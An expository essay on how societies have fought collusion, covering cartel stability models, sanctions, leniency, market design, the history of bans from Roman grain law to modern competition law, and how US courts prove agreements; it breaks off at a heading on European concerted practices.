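# How human societies have tried to prevent collusion: a taxonomy of mechanisms across markets and institutions

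## What collusion is and the points at which it can be attacked

Collusion is secret or tacit cooperation among parties who ought to act independently, for their own benefit and at the expense of others. The standard example is a cartel, in which competing firms agree on prices, output, customers or territories. Bidders for a road contract collude when they agree on who will win it and at what price (bid-rigging). An inspector and a factory collude when the factory pays him to overlook what he finds there. In each case, someone relied on the parties to act independently. A town that asks five builders for bids, for example, learns what a road should cost only if each builder works out its price separately.

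Public purchasing, one target of collusion, accounts for about 13% of GDP and nearly 30% of government spending across the mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, according to the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026). Governments, professions and the organisers of markets have tried bans, fines, prison, rewards for informers, audits, sealed bids, codes of conduct and the rotation of officials. Whether any of these works depends on the agreement the colluders have to keep among themselves and on what makes them keep it.

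### Rivals and overseers

Some definitions of collusion are very broad. Development banks define it as an "arrangement between two or more parties designed to achieve an improper purpose", wording that IACRC's *Elements of Proof of Collusive Practices* reproduces for investigators. *A Taxonomy of Collusion in Information Systems*, by Armbruster, Kannengießer and colleagues, describes it as covert cooperation to gain unfair advantages or to harm others. Both definitions cover a ring of bidders and a bribed inspector, which is convenient for a bank that wants to exclude dishonest contractors. But they are too broad for choosing a remedy, because the two arrangements hold together for different reasons.

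Rivals who collude are in what the OECD calls a horizontal relationship. They sell to the same customers, and each could leave the arrangement at any moment by quoting a lower price. Collusion between an overseer and the party overseen is vertical. Economists treat it as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a ministry or a firm's owners, cannot watch an agent in person and appoints a supervisor to do it. The supervisor and the agent then make a deal at the principal's expense. The supervisor has no price to undercut. He sells his silence to the agent, and a single sale may be enough for the collusion to succeed.

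*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) builds a theory of organisations around such coalitions and argues that they can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two forms of the deal. The supervisor may check and then misreport the result, or he may take payment beforehand and not check at all. A second look at the evidence can expose a false report, but it helps less when the supervisor gathered no evidence.

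A remedy for one kind of collusion can make the other easier. Publishing every bid lets outsiders check an official's choice of contractor, but it also lets cartel members check one another. The OECD acknowledges this trade-off and recommends being open about procedures and tender information, but more cautious about disclosing commercially sensitive data promptly and in detail. When a bribed official protects a ring of bidders, the collusion is much harder to detect because everyone who could report it has less reason to.

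### With words and without

Collusion among rivals can be explicit, with meetings, telephone calls and written quotas, or tacit, with firms keeping prices high by watching and responding to one another's moves without communicating. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report to the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) call this tacit behaviour "collusion" only because its outcome may resemble that of a cartel. They concede that "tacit coordination" would suit lawyers better.

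Lawyers have difficulty with collusion because statutes forbid agreements, and courts in practice look for evidence that the firms communicated. Game theorists look only at conduct. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) compares the two approaches. Under its economic definition, a firm competes if it sets the price that earns it the most at that moment, given what its rivals are doing. Firms collude when they hold prices above the competitive level by rewarding restraint with later profits and punishing undercutting with losses.

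High prices alone therefore do not prove collusion, even to an economist. Chassang and Ortner cite the Diamond paradox, a 1971 result showing that if shopping around takes customers some time or money, every seller may charge the monopoly price without any threats or promises, however many sellers there are. A scheme of reward and punishment also does not always hurt the buyer, since it can keep quality up when the buyer purchases repeatedly from the same group of sellers.

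Even if tacit collusion pays as well as explicit collusion, cartels probably take the risk of talking because firms must first settle on a price and on market shares, and theory allows many possible arrangements without singling one out. A firm that raises its price before its rivals know which arrangement to follow loses its customers. Chassang and Ortner mention laboratory experiments that also point to communication as an important way to establish cooperation.

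### When a cartel holds together

Suppose that n firms sell the same product at the same unit cost, and that together they earn a profit π in each period at the agreed price. Each takes π/n. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period, which lies between 0 and 1. A firm that stays in the cartel earns π/n now, an amount worth δπ/n next period, δ²π/n in the period after, and so on; the series adds up to (π/n)/(1 − δ). A firm that shaves its price takes the whole market, and so the whole of π, but only once. Its rivals then cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything afterwards. Staying in pays if

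(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum discount factor needed to sustain a cartel depends on the number of firms, not the size of the market. Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and four need 0.75. With two firms, π = 100 and δ = 0.6, staying in the cartel is worth 50/0.4 = 125 and cheating is worth 100, so the cartel holds. Adding a third firm reduces the value of staying in to 33.3/0.4, or about 83, while cheating is still worth 100. The cartel then collapses because each member has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to gain by cheating.

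According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the threat of a price war works only if the punishment would cost the cheat enough and the other firms would find it in their interest to carry it out when the time comes. A return to ordinary competition meets the second requirement automatically. Harsher measures cost the punishers money too, so they make sense only for firms that plan for the long run. In the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, for example, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with the vessels of a targeted competitor.

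As a forecast, the condition predicts far too much collusion. If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate R, Ivaldi and colleagues show that collusion is sustainable whenever R ≤ 1/(n − 1). At 5% per period, 21 firms could hold the monopoly price, which few people would expect. The basic model leaves out the difficulty of reaching an understanding, entry by new firms, and differences among members. A firm with market share s needs δ ≥ 1 − s, so at δ = 0.6 a member with 30% of the market would cheat, although one with half the market would not. The condition is more useful for comparing situations, because whatever raises the threshold makes collusion harder.

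So far there is no law in the picture. Let ρ be the detection probability, the chance in any period that the authorities catch and punish the cartel, and let F be the fine for each member. Suppose that a cartel which has paid its fines simply resumes, and that a firm which cheats is still liable for the period in which it does so. The cartel then holds if

(π/n − ρF)/(1 − δ) ≥ π − ρF.

Subtracting one period's net profit, π/n − ρF, from both sides gives a form that is easier to read:

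δ(π/n − ρF)/(1 − δ) ≥ π − π/n.

The right side is what a firm gains today by undercutting, and the left side is the future profit it gives up. The expected fine ρF appears only on the left. A firm that cheats risks the fine once, while a firm that stays in the cartel risks it every period, so fines can destabilize a cartel that is still profitable. In the two-firm example, an expected fine of 10 lowers the left side from 75 to 60. The cartel survives because the gain from undercutting is only 50, but an expected fine of about 17 would eliminate the remaining margin.

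The model assumes that detection does not break up the cartel for good. If it did, the future would be worth less to the cartel's members and collusion would be harder to sustain. The model also assumes that a loyal member and a cheat face the same ρ, which may make enforcement look more effective than it is. Chassang and Ortner note that a cartel could use the prospect of a regulatory crackdown to deter defectors. If a sudden fall in prices prompts an investigation, enforcement makes cheating less attractive and helps to hold the cartel together.

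### Which term each device changes

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts anti-collusion mechanisms into five categories, for later use on AI agents. The categories and tools in the table come from that paper, but the last column follows from the stability condition.

| Category | Tools | Effect on the stability condition |
|---|---|---|
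| Sanctions | Fines, debarment (exclusion from contracts), imprisonment | Raise F; debarment also takes away future shares of π |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Leniency programmes, rewards for whistleblowers, anonymous hotlines | Lift the expected fine from a cheat who reports; raise ρ for those who stay |
| Monitoring and auditing | Audits, statistical screens, detection of anomalies by machine learning | Raise ρ |
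| Market design and structural measures | Auction formats, restrictions on signalling, easier entry | Raise n or delay the punishment of a cheat |
| Governance | Declarations, open data, oversight bodies, staff rotation | Raise ρ indirectly; partly outside the condition |

Leniency, meaning immunity or a reduced penalty for a member who reports the cartel, makes cheating more attractive relative to staying loyal. In the earlier example, with an expected fine of 10, staying in is worth 40/0.4 = 100 and cheating is worth 90. If the cheat can also report the cartel and escape the fine, cheating is worth 100 as well, so the firm becomes indifferent even though neither the fine nor the rate of detection has changed. But if all members can count on a discount once somebody has confessed, loyal members also expect a smaller fine, which makes staying in more attractive.

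Market design can deter collusion without anyone identifying a guilty firm. Suppose that rivals take two periods to notice that a member has undercut them. The cheat earns 100 and then another 60 in present value, for a total of 160, compared with 125 from staying in. Awarding contracts half as often has a similar effect, since the relevant discount factor becomes δ² = 0.36, below the 0.5 that two firms need to sustain collusion. Idowu and colleagues report that the standard advice favours sealed bids because a member of the ring can undercut the agreed price without the others detecting it immediately. Market design is especially important against tacit collusion, because where the law finds no agreement it imposes no fine, so F is zero and raising ρ achieves nothing by itself. The remaining options are to change the number of firms or how quickly they can see and respond to one another.

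Governance is the loosest of the categories because some of its measures fall outside the condition. A certificate in which bidders attest that they have not consulted competitors raises ρ, since prosecutors can prove a false statement more easily than collusion itself. But staff rotation guards against collusion by overseers, and a condition about price-cutting does not apply to them.

### Gaps in the five categories

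Idowu and colleagues assume that collusion is banned. Without a ban, there would be no fines and no immunity to offer, and cartel members might be able to sue a cheat for breach of contract. A firm that had to hand over its gain as damages would no longer "take π once", so the cartel would hold at discount factors far below the threshold. Refusing to enforce cartel agreements is therefore a measure against collusion in its own right, and it takes effect before anyone levies a fine.

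They also barely cover self-regulation, in which the members of an occupation or market set and enforce their own rules. They include ethical codes under governance but omit guilds, professional bodies and exchanges. Such bodies are hard to place in any scheme of remedies, because one that can discipline members for fraud may use the same power to punish members who charge too little.

The account of human practice describes two safeguards against deals between overseers and those they oversee: placing independent observers at bid evaluations, and rotating staff to counter "cognitive capture", in which regulators gradually adopt the industry's outlook. It does not discuss observers who accept bribes.

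Idowu and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness, which is that they treat the mechanisms largely independently. In the stability condition, ρ and F are multiplied, so even a huge fine has no deterrent effect if there is no chance of detection. Some of the tools also work against each other. Open data, listed under governance, may give a cartel the information that restrictions on signalling, listed under market design, are meant to withhold.

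Armbruster and colleagues classify the collusion rather than the remedies, using 19 dimensions drawn from 68 academic publications and 17 legal cases. One dimension is how a group controls its members. Of the eight example cases they classify, six relied on incentives and two on the authority of a leader or governing structure. The stability condition describes groups that rely on incentives. Where members obey orders, removing whoever gives the orders may accomplish more than increasing the reward for cheating.

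### Enforcement as a process

Chassang and Ortner organize the subject by the stages of a case, using American law as their model. Statutes and precedents provide the framework. An authority or a private party detects something suspicious through public data or an informer, and the authority considers whether it can prosecute. If it can, the plaintiff must persuade a court to hear the case. The plaintiff gains access to the firms' private documents only after the court agrees, and the trial follows. At several points the authority may prefer to settle by a consent order, in which the firms agree to stop certain conduct without admitting guilt. If prices look too high but there is no evidence of conspiracy, or if the court finds for the defendants, the authority can only attempt containment, for example by encouraging new firms to enter the market.

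Seen this way, ρ is the product of the rates at which cartels are detected, heard in court and punished. Suppose an authority detects one cartel in three, half of those cases get a hearing and 60% of the hearings end in punishment. Settlements aside, ρ is then 0.1. A screening method that doubled the detection rate would double ρ only if courts kept hearing and convicting at the same rates, and cases that rest on statistical patterns alone are the most likely to be refused a hearing. The stages also affect one another through settlements, because firms concede more when they have reason to fear a trial.

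For these reasons, Chassang and Ortner advise against trying to design an optimal system as a whole. They think too many of the stages are poorly understood and it is more sensible to look for bottlenecks and deal with them one at a time. Their sequence includes the ban, which the five categories leave out, and its last stage overlaps with market design. However, it describes competition cases and assumes the authority wants to win them, so a different sequence would be needed for an authority that has made its own arrangement with the firms.

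## Bans on price agreements from Roman grain law to modern cartel law

Fines, leniency and audits all presuppose a ban on price agreements. The weaker kind of ban makes an agreement unenforceable in court but leaves its members free to keep it if they can. A stronger ban also lets the state punish them for making it. Many older laws instead punished people who made food expensive, including traders who had agreed on a price.

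### Roman grain and Roman trades

Some lawyers begin the history of these bans in Athens, where grain dealers stood trial around 386 BC for coordinating their purchases. Lowenstein (2018), in *Restraints of Trade in Ancient Athens*, warns against concluding much from the case, because neither the law nor the conduct is clear from the surviving speech and nobody knows how the trial ended.

The historian Livy reports that in 189 BC two aediles, the magistrates in charge of Rome's markets, fined grain dealers for holding back supplies and spent the money on twelve gilded shields. *Conductas colusorias* (Zamora Manzano and Ortega Gonzalez, 2018) discusses this case alongside a joke by the playwright Plautus. In one of his comedies, a hungry character threatens to prosecute the men who have conspired to keep him from his food, and wants a fine of ten dinners. Nobody has identified the law behind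 the joke, but it would only have worked if the audience knew of such a law.

The Julian law on the grain supply probably dates from 18 BC, under Augustus, although the historian Theodor Mommsen attributed it to Julius Caesar. The statute is lost, but Justinian's Digest, a collection of extracts from legal writers, preserves a summary by the jurist Ulpian, who wrote more than two centuries after the law was passed. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Enactments of Justinian. The Digest or Pandects. Book XLVIII*, the law penalised anyone who did anything, or formed any association, that might raise the price of provisions. It also forbade delaying a ship or a sailor. The fine was 20 aurei (gold coins).

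An agreement was therefore one way of committing the offence, but a single merchant could also commit it by keeping a ship in port. This broad rule made sense in a city that depended on imported grain. Söğüt (2019), in *A General Outlook on The Issue of Trade Restrictions in Roman Law*, notes that Roman merchants' cartels were short-lived because they could keep competitors out for a season but lacked the expensive facilities to keep them out permanently. Even so, one season was long enough to cause hunger. The authorities also relaxed the usual limits on who could bring a charge, and the prefect in charge of the food supply would hear accusations from women, soldiers, slaves and people disgraced by a conviction.

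A separate passage of the Digest dealt with hoarders, including rich landowners who refused to sell at a fair price while they waited for a worse harvest. According to Zamora Manzano and Ortega Gonzalez, officials usually barred merchants from trade, sometimes banished them, and sent people of low rank to forced labour.

Zeno's constitution of 483 comes much closer to a modern cartel law. It appears in Justinian's Code, the companion collection of imperial legislation, which Scott (1932) also translated in *The Enactments of Justinian. The Code. Book IV*. The ban covered clothing, fish and anything else in common use. Zeno forbade traders to agree on minimum prices, and the agreement itself was an offence whether or not it caused hunger. He also forbade builders to agree not to take over jobs that others had started. Such agreements left owners of half-built houses dependent on the first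 builder. His law allowed anyone to finish abandoned work and to report these pacts without paying court costs.

Zeno's law, addressed to the prefect, punished anyone who ran a monopoly with the loss of all his property and exile for life. The heads of trades who fixed prices owed 50 pounds of gold, equal to 3,600 of the gold coins then in circulation. The prefect's staff owed 40 pounds if they failed to apply the law because of bribery, connivance or any other fault. The Latin text printed by Zamora Manzano and Ortega Gonzalez clearly gives the two sums this way, though Scott's English translation swaps them.

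The fine on officials shows that Zeno foresaw that traders might make deals with the officials policing them, but it may have been too small to prevent this. The head of a trade who faced a fine of 50 pounds could offer 45 for silence, and an office that risked a fine of 40 would gain by accepting even if it expected to be caught. The Code lists the penalties but doesn't indicate how often anyone paid them.

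Emperors had contributed to the problem by granting monopolies. Ten years before Zeno's ban, the emperor Leo had threatened to strip officials of their posts and property if they helped applicants obtain such grants. Zeno extended his ban to monopolies held under an imperial grant, past or future.

### Hoarding, high prices and agreements

The communes, or self-governing cities, of medieval Italy legislated against restraints on competition, and Florence's statutes of 1322 and 1325 drew on Zeno. Corradi (2018), in *Notes on Competition and Justum Pretium Theory and Practice in Medieval Italy*, explains that the communes also fixed the prices of basic goods, often to prevent riots. A ban on agreements leaves each seller free to choose a price, whereas with a price ceiling the city sets a limit for all of them. Corradi adds that merchants often squeezed the profits of the artisans who supplied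 them. A city that broke up an artisans' agreement could therefore be helping powerful buyers as much as poor consumers.

In a statute of 1552, the English Parliament defined three offences against the market. Forestalling meant buying goods on their way to market, or persuading sellers to keep them away. Regrating meant buying goods in a market and reselling them there or in another nearby. Engrossing meant buying up large stocks, such as standing corn, to resell. One person could commit any of the three without consulting a competitor.

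Agreements came under other statutes, such as an Act of 1548 that forbade butchers, bakers and other food sellers to agree on minimum prices, and workmen to agree on wages or hours. An offender was fined £10 the first time and could lose an ear the third time. The state set many prices and wages at the time, and guilds set others, so the Act did more to protect official prices from private ones than to protect competition.

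The rules against hoarding lost intellectual support in the 18th century. A dealer who buys grain after the harvest and sells it in spring raises the autumn price, but he also leaves more to eat when stocks run low. Adam Smith compared the popular fear of engrossing and forestalling to the fear of witchcraft. Parliament repealed the main statutes in 1772, but judges still treated the practices as common-law offences. In 1800 a London jury convicted a corn dealer, John Rusby, of buying oats and reselling some of them at a higher price on the same day. The higher court divided evenly on whether such reselling, known as regrating, was still a crime, and Rusby escaped punishment. Parliament abolished the offences in 1844.

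Dealers who agree to sell less can raise the price in every season, so Smith's argument does not excuse such agreements. But the law against them was little more effective. In 1710 Parliament responded to high prices in London by outlawing contracts that restricted the coal trade. The mine owners of north-east England nevertheless ran a cartel known as the Limitation of the Vend from 1771 until 1845, with interruptions, in which a committee gave each colliery a quota. No public body was responsible for stopping them.

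Parliament was stricter with workers than with employers. Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, a worker who joined others to demand higher pay risked up to three months in prison. The second Act also forbade employers to combine to reduce wages, but the penalty was a £20 fine. In practice, magistrates chose which combinations to pursue. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824 and restored some of the restrictions a year later.

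### Contracts that no court will enforce

English judges meanwhile developed a remedy that required no prosecutor. Under the doctrine of restraint of trade, courts would not enforce a promise to limit one's own business unless the restriction was reasonable. In Dyer's Case, in 1414, a man sued over a dyer's promise not to work in the same town for six months. The judge said that if the plaintiff had been present, he would have gone to prison until he paid the king a fine. Later courts accepted limited restraints because a buyer would pay little for a bakery if the seller could open another next door.

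The doctrine also applied to agreements among employers and producers. In *Hilton v Eckersley* (1855), Lancashire mill owners had each signed a £500 bond to follow the majority's decisions on wages and hours. When one of them broke the agreement, the others sued for the money, and the judges refused to award it.

The stability condition shows how much that refusal matters. Suppose that members of a cartel sign a contract with a penalty K for undercutting, and that courts reliably enforce it. A cheat then keeps only π − K, and staying in pays if

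(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π − K, or δ ≥ 1 − (π/n)/(π − K).

Ten firms that share a cartel profit of 100 equally need a discount factor of at least 0.9 to sustain the cartel without a contract. A contractual penalty of 80 for cheating lowers this threshold to 0.5, and a penalty of 90 removes it, because a firm that cheated would keep only the 10 it was already earning. Nullity, the rule that such a contract has no legal force, returns the threshold to 0.9.

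It also doesn't require an authority to find the cartel, because a member who has broken the agreement will tell the judge about it as his defence.

But making an agreement void does not stop the parties from keeping it by other means, and it gives customers no remedy. Cartels responded by enforcing their agreements privately. Some required members to deposit money in a common fund, which could keep it if they cheated. Others sold through a joint office that handled all orders. British trade associations between the wars fined dealers who cut prices and put those who would not pay on a "stop list", after which no member would supply them. In *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937), the House of Lords held that an association could lawfully demand money from a dealer for keeping him off the list, so it had little need of a court to enforce its prices.

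Treating cartel agreements as void also did not help competitors whom a cartel drove out. In the *Mogul Steamship* case (1892), shipping companies in the China tea trade offered rebates to loyal customers and cut freight rates to exclude an outsider. The House of Lords found that the outsider had no claim for damages, even if the companies could not have enforced their agreement against one another.

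Germany, by contrast, let cartels enforce their contracts in court. Saxon producers of wood pulp had agreed to sell only through a common office, and one of them sold directly to customers. The association sued for the penalties in the contract, and in February 1897 the Reichsgericht, the highest civil court, upheld its claim. The judges reasoned that when prices fall so low that producers face ruin, an agreement to raise them may serve the public as well as the industry. They held that freedom of trade protected a business from the state but did not prevent it from binding itself. The ruling made ordinary price agreements enforceable but left room to strike down a cartel that aimed at a true monopoly or at exploiting consumers.

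In a 1914 case about a salt producers' association, the House of Lords treated the businessmen as the best judges of what was reasonable between them, and would not assume that higher prices harmed the public. English judges could still refuse to enforce such agreements, but they had become reluctant to do so.

### From void contracts to crimes

American courts had inherited the English doctrine and generally refused to enforce producers' pools. This made loose cartels fragile and gave firms a reason to combine more tightly. In 1882, owners in the oil industry did so by handing their shares to a board of trustees, who then ran the separate companies as one. A member of a trust could not undercut the others because it no longer set its own price.

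Canada was the first of the two countries to pass a national statute, in 1889. The statute made it a crime to conspire to limit competition "unduly", but only if the parties had acted "unlawfully". Under English common law, most cartel agreements were unenforceable but not criminal, so prosecutors had little basis for charges until Parliament removed the word "unlawfully" in 1900.

The US Congress passed the Sherman Act, sponsored by Senator John Sherman, in 1890 amid anger among farmers and small businesses at the trusts and railways. Senator George Hoar, one of its drafters, presented it as the old common-law doctrine with a means of enforcement. The Act made it a crime to restrain trade between states by any contract, combination or conspiracy, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 and a year in prison. Government lawyers could ask a court to dissolve the arrangement, and anyone harmed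 by it could sue for three times their loss. This gave customers a reason to go to court, where they had no standing when the law merely treated such agreements as void.

In March 1897, the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of railways that set freight rates west of the Missouri. The railways argued that their rates were reasonable and prevented ruinous competition, much the same defence that the German court in Leipzig had accepted a few weeks earlier in its judgment on wood pulp. Five of the nine judges rejected it because the statute covered "every" contract and, they said, a court had no business deciding which cartel prices were fair.

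Enforcement developed slowly and was not always directed at the expected targets. An early success, in 1893, was against striking workers in New Orleans. Theodore Roosevelt's government later brought 45 cases and William Taft's brought 75. Congress exempted trade unions in 1914. Firms that could no longer fix prices could still merge, and many did around 1900, although cheap finance and new technology also encouraged mergers.

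### Cartels by order of the state

Few countries followed the American example before 1945, and the United States itself departed from it for a time. Congress exempted export cartels in 1918. In 1933, during the Depression, the National Industrial Recovery Act let industries write "codes of fair competition", many with minimum prices or limits on output, and gave them the force of law. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1935 because Congress had delegated too much power, not because it had authorised cartels.

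Germany supervised cartels before it began forcing firms to join them. A decree of 1923 let a member leave a cartel for a serious reason, and required a cartel to get permission from the head of a special court before seizing a member's deposit or organising a boycott. Both rules targeted the means cartels used to hold their members together, but the agreements themselves remained lawful. In 1933 the new Nazi government gave the economics minister power to create cartels and force firms to join them. A Japanese law of 1931 had already allowed the government to impose a cartel's agreement on firms outside it, and Britain's Coal Mines Act of 1930 had made output quotas compulsory.

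A compulsory cartel does not have to meet the stability condition, because its members cannot legally leave. If the state also controls who may invest, it removes the threat of new entrants. In these industries, governments enforced cartels that a court applying the doctrine of restraint of trade would have refused to enforce.

Policy changed after the Second World War. American officials believed that cartels had made it easier for the Nazis to take control of German industry, and the Allies imposed bans in occupied Germany and Japan. Japan's law dates from 1947, but amendments in 1953 again allowed cartels in depressed industries. West Germany passed a statute in 1957. In the same year, six countries signed the Treaty of Rome, which prohibited agreements that restrict competition and affect trade between member states. The treaty made these agreements automatically void and provided for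 fines, but it allowed exemptions for agreements whose benefits reached consumers.

The ban then spread gradually. Australia adopted its main modern statute in 1974, while the Netherlands tolerated many cartels until a new law took effect in 1998. The European Union exempted agreements among liner shipping companies, the business at issue in the *Mogul* case, until 2008. More than a hundred jurisdictions now have competition laws, most of them passed since 1990.

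### Inherited words and changing policies

Some writers present modern cartel law as the latest stage of a tradition that began in Rome. Zamora Manzano and Ortega Gonzalez describe the collusive practices in Spain's 2007 competition law as a faithful reflection of Roman law. The wording is similar. Spain forbids agreements that fix prices directly or indirectly, as Zeno did, and its criminal code punishes people who withdraw essential goods from the market to force up prices, much as Roman officials punished hoarders. One textual line of descent runs from Zeno through Justinian's Code to Florence, and another runs from English restraint-of-trade law to the Sherman Act.

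A policy of protecting competition is harder to trace. In Scott's translation, the book of the Code that contains Zeno's ban also limits an association of merchants to 563 members and has the prefect's court fill vacancies. Another law in the same book orders the confiscation of salt from anyone who trades in it without permission from the holders of the state's salt leases. Emperors who objected to private monopolies still ran or licensed others. England's Statute of Monopolies, passed in the 1620s to curb royal grants, likewise exempted the guilds.

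In 440 the emperor Valentinian III readmitted Greek traders to Rome, citing the need for plentiful supplies, after jealous local shopkeepers had got them expelled. He was letting in more sellers to help buyers, so Söğüt goes a little too far in stating that measures to promote competition as a way of keeping prices down were unknown in antiquity. But Valentinian also kept fixed prices and punished traders who departed from them, so he was not relying on competition to set the price.

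Hawk (2018), in *Antitrust in History*, finds laws against price fixing in many premodern societies, but they mostly covered retail markets and staple foods, and lawmakers did not separate economic aims from moral or political ones. These societies had no merger control and little law on what a dominant firm could do by itself.

Germany provides the strongest evidence against an unbroken tradition from Roman to modern bans. Its lawyers had studied Justinian's texts for centuries, yet its highest court enforced cartel contracts. English courts, where Roman law had much less influence, refused to enforce them. If Zeno's ban had remained influential, one would expect the reverse. Legislators seem instead to have returned to an old prohibition when prices or politics made it attractive, and dropped it when they preferred stable prices, secure supplies or an industry they could control.

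### British industry after 1956

Economists can rarely compare industries that collude with industries that do not, because cartels are normally secret. The long toleration of cartels made this easier in Britain, where price agreements were legal and common in the early 1950s and many firms had no reason to conceal them. The Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956 then required firms to enter their agreements in a public register and defend them before a new court.

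The law presumed that a registered agreement was against the public interest. To save it, the members had to show one of several listed benefits, such as protecting the public from injury or preventing serious local unemployment, and then persuade the court that the benefit outweighed the harm. In January 1959 the court struck down the cotton spinners' minimum-price scheme even though it accepted that ending the scheme would cost jobs. Other industries concluded that they had little chance of winning, and firms abandoned most of the more than 2,000 registered agreements without a hearing. A few survived, including those of the cement makers and the book publishers.

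The economist George Symeonidis used this change as a natural experiment in *The Effects of Competition* (2002). From the register and other records, he identified manufacturing industries in which agreements had restricted price competition before the Act. He compared their development from the 1950s to the 1970s with that of industries without such agreements. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as general economic growth. The remaining difference can be attributed to the Act, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel.

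The evidence on prices is indirect, because no consistent series tracks what customers actually paid across all these industries. Histories of individual trades show that price competition broke out in many of them, sometimes years after the formal agreement ended. In the meantime, some trade associations switched to "information agreements", under which members told one another their prices without promising to charge any particular amount. These exchanges let firms notice undercutting quickly, which a cartel must do to hold its prices. Parliament did not extend the register to information agreements until 1968.

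The finding on concentration is firmer. In the industries that had lost their cartels, the largest firms' share of sales rose relative to the comparison group. Symeonidis explains this with a theory of entry and exit. If a cartelised industry earns 100 before fixed costs and each firm has fixed costs of 10, the industry can support ten firms. If competition reduces the total to 50, only five can cover their costs, and the rest close or sell out. The survivors earn the same as before, which fits his finding that the Act had no clear lasting effect on profitability.

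The ban may still have worked, because customers can pay lower prices in a market with five competing firms than in one with ten firms in a cartel, and the economy no longer bears the fixed costs of the other five. In a 2008 study of wages and productivity, Symeonidis also found that collusion had slowed the growth of output per worker, with no sign that it had raised workers' pay.

A ban that ends explicit agreements may still make tacit collusion easier if it leaves fewer firms in an industry. In the basic model, ten firms need a discount factor of at least 0.9 to sustain a high price without a contract, while five need only 0.8. Britain had no general control of mergers until 1965, so for nearly a decade firms that had lost the right to agree on prices could buy one another instead.

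## What the law counts as collusion and how it is proved

A ban on price agreements does not cover firms that keep prices high without agreeing. For example, one of two petrol stations facing each other might raise its price, and the other might follow because a lower price would win it customers only until the first station reversed the increase. Agreeing to this by telephone would be a crime in the United States, but if the owners only watched each other's signs, they have probably broken no law, although drivers pay the same price.

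Economists count firms as colluding when the threat of a price war keeps the price up, whether or not the firms have an agreement. When each firm knowingly matches its rivals without an agreement, lawyers call it conscious parallelism. The economist Joseph Harrington, whose work Chassang and Ortner discuss, calls the gap between the economic and legal definitions the "conscious parallelism loophole".

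### Price-fixing and the rule of reason

The Sherman Act bans "every" contract in restraint of trade, but almost any contract restrains somebody's trade. American courts therefore came to judge most agreements under a rule of reason, in which the plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition and the defendants can answer with its benefits. But price-fixing and bid-rigging are illegal per se, so the plaintiff has to prove that the firms agreed but not that the price was too high.

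*Addyston Pipe* (1899) is an early example of the stricter approach. Six makers of cast-iron pipe, which cities bought by tender, had formed an association that reserved some cities for individual members. For other contracts, the members held a private auction before the public one. Whoever offered the largest "bonus" to the common pool won the right to the job, and the others submitted higher bids for show. The judges found that a Chattanooga foundry could have delivered pipe to Atlanta at a profit for $17 or $18 a ton, but the association's rules forbade it to bid below $24.25.

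The companies argued that their prices were reasonable. William Taft, then an appeals judge and later president, rejected this defence in 1898, and the Supreme Court largely upheld his decision a year later. Taft distinguished between a restriction that supports a legitimate deal, such as the sale of a bakery, and one whose only purpose is to suppress competition. He saw no reliable way for judges to decide how much of the second kind of restriction was good for the public.

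A per se rule is easy for courts to apply and for firms to follow, but it can prohibit a harmless agreement. The rule of reason avoids that mistake but requires long trials that plaintiffs usually find harder to win. A defendant facing the per se rule can sometimes get a fuller hearing by showing that the agreement plausibly benefits competition, and according to Chassang and Ortner, the defendant bears the burden of showing this. In most cartel cases, however, the parties dispute whether there was an agreement at all.

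### Evidence of an agreement

The Supreme Court once accepted fairly indirect proof of collusion. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a chain of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors. He said he would keep showing their films only if they required the cheaper cinemas that showed the films later to charge at least 25 cents and stop including them in double bills. Each letter named all eight distributors as recipients. They largely complied, although a distributor that imposed the restrictions alone would have lost business to the others. The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the demands among themselves. The Court thought it was enough that each distributor knew that joint action was "contemplated and invited" and took part.

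*American Tobacco* (1946) involved even less communication. The three largest cigarette makers charged almost identical prices from 1928 to 1940 and changed them together. In 1931, when tobacco leaf was cheap and customers were short of money, one company raised its price and the other two matched it within a day. The Court upheld their convictions, ruling that a jury could infer a conspiracy from a course of dealing as well as from words.

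Judges later demanded stronger evidence of an agreement. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that conscious parallelism was not by itself a conspiracy, so plaintiffs also had to show "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely than independent decisions. Examples include private exchanges of price information and conduct that would have cost a firm money unless its rivals did the same.

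Some plus factors do little to distinguish tacit collusion from a cartel. For example, a firm that declines to undercut its rivals gives up immediate profit in both cases. Evidence of contact between the firms is therefore more useful. Harrington found that plaintiffs who persuaded a court almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication.

That evidence is usually in the firms' own files, which plaintiffs can search only after a court lets the case proceed. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to reach that stage. Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories, mainly because none of them had entered. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own reasons not to expand. Plaintiffs must now allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can see the documents. The judges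 worried that innocent firms would otherwise settle weak cases to avoid the cost of the search.

The plaintiffs in the *Text Messaging* litigation met that test but lost the case. Four mobile operators with about 90% of the American market had moved to a uniform price structure and raised prices by a third while costs were falling. The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had exchanged price information through a trade association. In 2010 an appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, let the case proceed. The plaintiffs then obtained an email in which a manager at one operator called the price increase collusive. But in 2015 the same court ruled for the companies, because the evidence fitted tacit collusion about as well as an agreement. The court also counted in the companies' favour that they had not raised prices simultaneously.

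### Concerted practices in Europe

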